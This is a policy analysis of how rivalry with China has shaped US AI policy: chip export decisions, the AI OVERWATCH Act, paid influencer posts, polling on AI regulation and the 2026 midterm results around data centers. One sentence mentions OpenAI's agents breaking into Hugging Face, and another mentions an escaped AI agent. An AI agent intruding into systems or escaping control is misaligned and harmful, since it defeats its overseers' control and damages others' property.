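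Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also reject the idea that Chinese developers work without restraint. China has been preparing a general AI law since 2023, has proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and in 2025 launched its own counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. These are mostly plans and institutions, though, and don't show that China tests its models for loss of control as thoroughly as a careful American developer would.

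Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because people may make it true by believing it. In the worked game, a Chinese official who is certain that the United States will go fast can choose only between payoffs of −1 and 20, so he will go fast too. For example, Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

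American companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to seek government funding and oppose regulation. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that a 2024 safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer's main funder has also supported groups that promoted the race under President Biden. These interests don't establish what China is doing.

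### What hawks can reply

Hawks reasonably respond to the evidence about China's aims by pointing out that aims can change quickly. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI". If the United States had given up its lead by then, it might not be able to regain that lead. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba already say they are pursuing AGI, although their companies spend far less than their American rivals.

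China also doesn't need AGI to threaten American interests. Ordinary improvements in AI already help armies choose targets, move supplies and jam enemy signals. The Freedom Bunker column warns that countries unable to buy American computing power in time will buy China's instead, and accept Chinese standards and political influence along with it. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

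These replies justify concern about China's military and exports, but they don't all support the same policy. A general who wants reliable targeting software has good reason to test it. A foreign government choosing between American and Chinese models may prefer the one that has passed credible safety tests, which is why Arbel and Tokson want the United States to compete on reliability as well as ability.

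Arbel and Tokson also doubt that anyone can gain the lasting lead that the race argument requires. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, but that lead depends on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. A lead in AI could also last if the leading model improved itself so fast that nobody could catch up, but they think shortages of hardware and electricity would slow that improvement.

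The possibility of a permanent lead also creates a problem for hawks, because the more a country could gain by winning the race, the more dangerous racing becomes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive, both of which make racing attractive. On those assumptions, a country that saw its rival about to win would have a strong reason to attack first. The race would also increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

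### Who accepts which premise

Most populists accept that a Chinese lead would be bad but deny that safety rules would cause one. Amy Kremer of Humans First said in September that she wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Bannon would protect the American lead by cutting China off from American chips and knowledge. That could offset the delay from a testing rule, but it would be unlikely to offset the long halt to superintelligence that he has also endorsed.

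Social conservatives often question the value of beating China in AI. Tim Estes's warning against copying China's values implies that victory is worth less if a country lets chatbots harm its children in order to win.

Libertarians readily believe that rules slow companies down, and Thierer's case against pauses relies partly on the argument that they would help China win the AI race. But libertarians who use this argument may regret it, because if losing to China would be a disaster, officials can use the same reasoning to demand subsidies, export controls and a government laboratory. Libertarians' other arguments against a licensing office don't depend on China.

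The tech right uses all three premises against domestic rules, but some of its members define winning modestly. Sacks says the United States will have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack", and his former White House colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If they are right, the contest is mainly about market share. A company can recover from losing some customers, so a few weeks of testing would be a small sacrifice. But if AGI is close, a mistake could be far more serious, which makes testing more valuable.

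China hawks are the most committed to the third premise, but they don't have to accept the other two. They can support security and testing rules that cause little delay, especially if those rules make American models harder to steal. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the leading developer can take more precautions when its lead is bigger. A hawk who thinks export controls are holding China back should therefore find a testing rule easier to accept than Sacks, who would sell China the chips.

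## Which safety policies rivalry with China has helped or blocked

David Sacks and his hawkish critics both want to beat China, but they disagree about whether to sell it chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The race frame presents AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must not lose. If she is right, that frame should have noticeably influenced which policies the government adopted.

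The obvious hypothesis is that rivalry with China helps policies that burden China or protect American technology, and hurts policies that delay American developers. The table lists eleven cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Policy | Whom it burdens | How people used the race frame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | States | Supporters said state rules would slow the country down | Failed in 2025 |
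| GAIN AI Act, giving American buyers first call on chips | Chinese buyers, American chipmakers | Both sides used it | Left out of the 2025 defense bill |
| Sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Eases a burden on Chinese buyers | Both sides used it | Approved in December 2025 |
| Rule on renting chips abroad | Chinese AI companies, foreign data centers | Supporters used it | In force since November 19, 2026 |
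| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chinese buyers, American chipmakers | Both sides used it | Cleared for the 2026 defense bill, not yet law |
| Export control on model weights | American developers, foreign customers | Critics attacked the wider rule it belonged to | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Mandatory approval before release | American developers | Opponents used it | Not adopted |
| Voluntary testing | Developers that agree to it | Officials presented it as national security work | Adopted |
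| Delays to Anthropic and OpenAI models, summer 2026 | American developers | Officials used export controls against Anthropic | Imposed for weeks |
| Limits on data centers | American developers | Opponents said the limits would help China | Adopted in many places |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Neither country's developers | Trump attacked calls for a slowdown, then met Xi | Agreed in September 2026 |

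The hypothesis fits four cases: the rule on rented chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act so far, mandatory approval and voluntary testing. It doesn't fit six others, and it makes no clear prediction about the talks with China. A different choice of cases would change the count, and the frame may have helped some policies that failed anyway. But four out of ten is low enough to suggest that other factors often matter more.

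### Two ways to beat China with chips

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Its 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for license applications, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

The case for denying China chips is that a country short of computing power has to train fewer or smaller models and can serve fewer users with them. Chinese engineers can partly compensate with clever methods, but they would do better with more chips. Hawks also fear that the chips will help China's armed forces. The policy depends on catching smugglers but not on China keeping a promise.

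Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks that refusing to sell chips to China is self-defeating. "We want the American tech stack to be the global standard," he said in the summer of 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China a weaker chip, the H20 (Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*). The stack is the chips and the software and models that engineers build on them. Switching is expensive once a company's engineers have written programs for Nvidia's chips, so China stays dependent on American technology if it keeps buying them. Its payments also fund Nvidia's research, while Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, loses customers.

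A former congressman makes a similar argument from history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, to keep their technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, which the rules didn't cover, and the American industry suffered. He thinks Congress is about to repeat the mistake, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

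The satellite story is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are largely inconclusive. The growth came after Trump had agreed to sell China better chips but before many, if any, had arrived, so both sides can cite it as evidence. Beijing had also been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the controls began. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and that risk gives Chinese buyers a reason to keep a domestic supplier in business however many American chips they can get. The bargain also gets worse for Washington as the chips improve, because each one gives China more computing power for about the same dependence.

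### The H200 decision and the licensing records

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The formal terms followed in January. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), they included a third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's U.S. sales, and Trump wanted a 25 percent fee for the government. Such a fee gives officials a financial reason to approve sales, a conflict of interest similar to the one Huddleston and DeHaven see in government shareholdings.

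On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, revealed the scale of the approvals by releasing normally confidential licensing records. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, or 26 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The buyers included Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, and together account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

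Far fewer chips may have reached China. Mathur (2026) points out in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the records list the orders as "not shipped", and Lau and colleagues write that none had shipped by May. Nvidia says it has "since stopped shipping" H200s to China, which suggests that some shipped later.

If every approved chip had arrived, China would have received about one and a half American chips for every chip Huawei shipped there in the first half of 2026. Nvidia says the government imposed strict conditions and limited volumes, and the Commerce Department approved only a quarter of what companies requested. But Chris McGuire, a former White House national security official, doubts that the department conducted a serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.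 Mast also says that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fakes set up for smuggling.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were able to rent access to them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to customers in China. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this.

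A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data center also needs permission if it starts serving such customers with chips it already has (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Operators that already serve them have 90 days to get a license. Officials will review applications case by case (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)).

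The limit seems odd given that officials had approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, a hundred times the number that now triggers the licensing rule for rented chips.

Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, canceled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rule also covers chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC paused some shipments while they waited for licenses.

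The bureau may have exceeded its authority. It had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House passed a bill, but the bureau acted before it became law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The bureau also now claims that its 2023 rules had prohibited such rentals all along. This is a good example for libertarians who object when officials find new powers in old statutes. But the burden falls mainly on Chinese companies and foreign firms that rent out computing power, which have little support in Congress.

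### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say in chip sales similar to its say in arms sales. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, under the original bill, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of each house to stop a sale he wanted.

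Some of Trump's supporters criticized the bill. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could use it to "greenlight" sales to China. The bill let Congress block licenses but not grant them, so it gave Jeffries no such power. Mast dismissed the criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points".

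A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had just failed. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. It burdened a rival and helped American buyers, so it should have been an ideal policy for people who see AI as a race with China. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove it from the annual defense bill. Negotiators left both the act and preemption of state AI laws out of the final text published that December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Supporters had presented both measures as ways to beat China.

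The AI OVERWATCH Act did better a year later. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to go into the new defense bill on December 3, 2026. Two related measures went in with it. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or account for advanced chips sold abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

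Accounts of the act's current text differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells. If Eastland is right, the ban would start one generation above the H200 and would not by itself reverse Trump's 2025 decision. Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwells, so Congress would largely be writing his position into law and making it harder for him to change his mind. The White House contributed the provisions on overseas data centers but has not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

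### What is known about the influencers

Loomer was one of about a dozen conservative influencers who attacked the bill within little more than a day, starting on January 15. The administration had formally approved H200 sales the day before. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their posts. Eight accounts talked about winning or losing the AI race, seven said the bill would strip Trump of power, and two made the same typing error, a lowercase L for the capital I in "AI". Several posts blamed Democrats for the bill, though all its sponsors were then Republicans. Sacks shared one of the posts and commented, "Correct."

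The matching phrases and the shared error are good evidence that some of the influencers copied from a common text. Model Republic acknowledges that they don't prove anyone paid for the posts, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, also found no direct evidence of payment. Several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a company that pays conservative personalities to post, but a political ally could have circulated the talking points for free. Nvidia had an obvious interest in defeating the bill and did not answer Model Republic's questions before publication.

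In November the Midas Project, the AI watchdog behind Model Republic, published evidence about other posts, including some that praised the H200 sales. It connected tracking links in the posts to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, and concluded that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably received money to promote articles favorable to the AI industry. Tracking links are stronger evidence of payment than matching phrases. But TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* notes that most of the 8,000 or so posts with these links were unrelated to AI. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* says nothing conclusively connects Nvidia to the campaigns, although its headline presents the payments as fact.

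Build American AI, a group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, reportedly paid creators to warn that Chinese AI threatened Americans' jobs and privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Conservatives could have seen these warnings alongside posts, probably also paid, that supported selling China the chips to build its AI.

The January posts failed in their immediate aim. Mast's committee approved the bill later that month by 42 votes to 2.

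### Protecting and testing American models

Protecting models from theft should be the easiest safety policy to promote as a way to beat China, since it would also keep dangerous models away from criminals. Yet the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not last. It required a license, with some exceptions, to export the weights of the most advanced models if their developers kept those weights private, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

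The Diffusion Rule also restricted chip sales around the world, and Huang welcomed Trump's decision to drop it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 order on rented chips. The administration abandoned the control on weights along with a chip policy that Nvidia opposed. The loss to security was probably small, because export licensing doesn't prevent theft. Requiring laboratories to guard their models properly would protect them better, but it would also impose costs on American developers. The AI Action Plan only proposed standards for high-security data centers.

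Companies have cited competition with China to oppose domestic rules since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition could make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors". The same argument may have helped defeat the Humans First proposal for mandatory approval. But Trump might have chosen voluntary testing even without it, because his party dislikes regulation.

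The restrictions that officials placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 don't fit the pattern, because they caused the kind of delay that appeals to rivalry with China are supposed to prevent. In Anthropic's case, officials used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries. This suggests that Republicans may tolerate a delay to an American company if officials can present it as a defense against foreign rivals, but resist the same delay when it looks like domestic regulation. Officials can present testing in a similar way, because the Commerce Department office that evaluates American models also measures how far behind China's models are.

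### Talking to Beijing

On September 25, 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

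That same month Trump had accused advocates of a slowdown of conspiring to help China. He could hold both positions because the agreement does not require anyone to slow down. A communication channel does not set either country back in the race, and both benefit if one can use it to explain that an escaped AI agent was an accident rather than an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Their rivalry made the hotline more useful, since a misunderstanding between rivals can start a war.

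The agreement falls far short of the treaty Bernie Sanders wants, but reactions to dialogue with China also depend on who takes part. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that allies of the technology industry criticized Sanders in the spring for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. Yet Speaker Mike Johnson, who cited China as his reason for rejecting a moratorium, was content for Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other.

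### Whether the frame changes minds

Politicians may use the frame to justify what they already wanted, so policy outcomes can't show whether it persuades anyone. A survey experiment can test this. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about competition with China, a message about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or none of these.

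Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The nationalist message made little difference. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by about a quarter.

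With roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. It also took place in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending, so it is weak evidence of how voters would now react to being told that a testing law helps China. A direct test would describe the same law to everyone and mention China to only half of them. Still, the answers suggest that many Americans don't think they have to choose between competing with China and cooperating with it.

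### Lobbying and the president's wishes

Comparing the two defense bills is the best way to separate the effect of appeals to rivalry with China from other influences. Banks championed both the GAIN AI Act and the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Both would burden Chinese buyers, and in each case supporters and opponents alike claimed to be beating China. Such appeals therefore can't explain why negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and accepted the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026.

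Several other things had changed. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing rejects. Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Mast had published the licensing records, and the White House was helping to draft the bill rather than trying to remove it. The scandal particularly damaged the case for selling chips, which treats Nvidia's success as America's. Mast said he had sworn an oath to his country, "not the United States of NVIDIA". All these changes came too close together to say which mattered most.

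Lobbying probably mattered more in 2025. Banks told Huang at the December 3 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat Banks's earlier bill. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Probe Aims to Expose Web of Influence*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to $1 million that Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million he paid to dine with Trump, and $25 million that Nvidia pledged for the White House ballroom. Both senators oppose the sales, and the payments don't prove that Nvidia bought the H200 decision, since Trump may have liked the revenue or the argument about the American stack.

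Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in January Nvidia's chief lawyer told the officials drafting the H200 terms that Trump "wants this to go fast". If that is accurate, the company was relaying the president's wishes to the officials meant to regulate it, and its lobbying would be nearly impossible to separate from his preferences.

Trump's preferences predict the outcomes in the table better than the race frame does. They match eight of the eleven, conflict with two, and are unclear on the AI OVERWATCH Act. But the match is not surprising, because he or his officials made seven of those eight decisions. When others decided, his White House got the GAIN AI Act removed but could not save the moratorium on state laws or prevent local limits on data centers.

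In both defeats, supporters of the China-race argument were asking Americans to give up something specific for the sake of the race. Transformer quotes a Republican named Paxton whose first thought about the moratorium was that it would undo a child-protection law she had just helped pass. People who live near a proposed data center worry about their electricity bills and water. Some industry allies blamed Chinese propaganda for the opposition to data centers, but experts told Capelouto that this explanation was far-fetched. In 2026 voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring.

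## What Republican voters want and what the 2026 elections show

In the November 2026 midterms, most Republicans told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, and most of them still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An opinion can be common among a party's voters without affecting how they vote. Pollsters may ask people whether they worry about AI, whether they want it regulated, which rules they would accept, or how much the issue matters to their vote. A high figure on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

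### Worry about AI and support for rules

In June 2025 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned. Using AI doesn't seem to remove this concern. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), 55 percent of Americans under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up from 31 percent in 2021, although 66 percent have used a chatbot.

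In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent said it should develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to win its technological competition with China, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for AI safeguards, has reported a similar margin of 9 to 1 in their favor.

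The Gallup question is better than most because it mentions a downside, slower progress. But it combines safety with data security, so someone worried about identity theft would give the same answer as someone worried about engineered diseases. It also doesn't ask whether people would accept a Chinese lead. A Republican who accepts some delay might still reject a rule if he thought it would let China win, and Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment didn't test that possibility. The 79 percent therefore shouldn't count as support for a moratorium.

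Republicans and Democrats disagree more about whether government can regulate AI well. In 2025 Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Republicans shared libertarians' distrust of regulators. But a Republican was president at the time, and the figures might reverse under a Democrat.

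These surveys came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They show that Republican support for AI rules in general did not depend on the incidents of 2026.

### Whether ideology predicts what people want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether political beliefs explain support for regulation. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The researchers then estimated how much each of several characteristics predicted the answer, holding the others constant.

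People who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation, and so were people who knew more about it. Once the researchers had accounted for risk perception and knowledge, left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies did not predict support.

Ideology could still matter. If conservatism made people less afraid of AI, and less fear made them less supportive of regulation, holding fear constant would hide that effect. Pew's finding that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned suggests that this is not a large problem in the United States. But Americans were only 14 percent of the study's sample, and the study measured ideology rather than party, so a pattern specific to Republicans could have disappeared in the average.

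Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether government or companies enforced the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other choices. Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. Americans favored safety and government enforcement but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

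Across the seven countries, people preferred government regulation to company self-regulation for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. Many voters fear losing their jobs to AI without wanting officials to decide how employers use it, so Josh Hawley's proposal that government reserve some occupations for humans may be less popular than those fears suggest.

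Another result partly supports the populists. Respondents with high incomes, a university education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents. But they also more strongly preferred government control to company control, which doesn't fit the populist picture of an elite that wants the companies left alone.

### Democrats' victory and the 56 percent

Democrats had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 by December 3, according to Commander (2026), *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Republicans are favored in both of the Louisiana runoffs on December 12, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Democrats also won a 56-seat majority in the Senate. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes voters as angry about high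 prices and the war with Iran, and concerned about corruption.

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Commentators quoted the combined 56 percent for weeks.

The figure is easy to overread because it measures the importance of one issue rather than its rank among several. The same voter could also have called prices and the war major factors. The figure also combines AI with data centers, though a person can use a chatbot every day and still object to a data center nearby, and it includes people who voted for Republicans. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, opposition to data centers was strong, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy,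 according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives better evidence that the issue affected votes. It reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. If about 300 of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be nearly 6 points, so Republicans may be evenly split. People who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is consistent with the issue having moved votes, but some people may have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted their candidate's view of data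 centers.

Voters in ten states voted directly on data centers in 41 local ballot measures and sided against the industry in 40 of them. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. The measures ranged from bans to nonbinding advisory votes. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the results probably overstate opposition in a typical town.

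### Were AI "boosters" more likely to lose?

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claimed that the lawmakers who most favored accelerating AI had been the most likely to lose. The magazine uses votes and public statements to score every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, 13 were boosters.

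That figure means little without the share of boosters among House Republicans who faced similar risks and won, which Newsweek doesn't give. The table shows how often 13 or more of 15 losers would be boosters if a member's record on AI had no effect on the result.

| Boosters among Republicans in comparable seats | Boosters expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
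| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

Newsweek's finding would be striking if 60 percent were boosters, but it is roughly what chance would produce if 80 or 90 percent were. The higher figures are plausible because Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers, well above the middle of the scale, and the bar for counting as a booster is low. Newsweek counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio as one, although its *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) gives him only 3.2.

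The 13 also have to be compared with candidates in similar seats. One of them, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, had won in 2024 by fewer than 1,000 votes, so she would have been vulnerable in a Democratic wave whatever her views on AI.

Newsweek's count is also out of date. At least seven defeated House Republicans are missing from its list of boosters. Gage names Juan Ciscomani and Tom Barrett, and Boston 25 News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* adds Richard Hudson and Jeff Crank. Virginia Foxx lost after a recount, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Scott DesJarlais and Brad Finstad were the last to lose. Together with the 13 boosters on Newsweek's list, that makes at least 20 defeats. Two of the seven may be the non-boosters in Newsweek's original 15, which would leave five to classify. Boosters would then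 make up between 65 percent of the 20 (if none of the five were boosters) and 90 percent (if all were).

Newsweek writes that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The magazine seems to have reached 60 percent by also counting Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received a great deal of industry money. One of the two boosters, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not a senator.

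Republicans who turned against data centers did not do noticeably better. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who scores 2.3, supported local moratoriums and lost, though CBS News' *Where Democrats won big in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that he also faced scrutiny for suing hundreds of his own patients over medical bills. Mike Rogers backed a moratorium in Michigan and lost. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Senate candidate Ken Paxton changed their positions late in the campaign and also lost. Voters may not believe candidates who switch late, so their defeats are weak evidence about how well an early and consistent critic could have done.

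### What the campaign money bought

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Groups aligned with the industry spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that favor stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The safety side also had industry money, as Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the largest safety network.

Leading the Future, the industry network, did much of its work early. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

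The results in the contested races and other notable contests that Gage names follow party more closely than views on AI.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Won 1 of 1 | Won 0 of 3 |
| Public First (safety) | Won 4 of 4 | Won 1 of 5 |

In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the AI industry, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by the safety network. A Republican deciding how to vote on an AI bill can learn little from these races, because support from either side rarely kept Republican candidates from losing.

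Two populist groups on the left, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed a perfect record because all of the candidates they opposed lost. Husted was on both lists, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of them, including Marshall, a critic of data centers, were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. That can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* lists him among the Democrats whom Leading the Future's affiliate had endorsed without spending money to support them.

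Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, Newsweek reports, five times what the industry's AI groups spent in total. Technology donors gave more than $600 million to Republican committees and groups, according to Miller and Morris, though not all of it was related to AI. Democrats used those donations to present Republicans as the party of technology billionaires.

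### Hawley's moratorium and the argument over the defeat

On November 11, Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centers (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). He included it in a list of things Senate Republicans should do in the six weeks before they lost their majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. A spokesperson said the moratorium would last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases (VoteWiser, *Josh Hawley*).

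The free-market wing of the party objected quickly. Townhall (2026) accused Republicans of giving up long-term prosperity for short-term votes, and argued that politicians who had failed to modernize the electrical grid were now blaming technology for the results. Economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem, but called a national moratorium a "blunt and economically costly response". He would instead make developers pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need.

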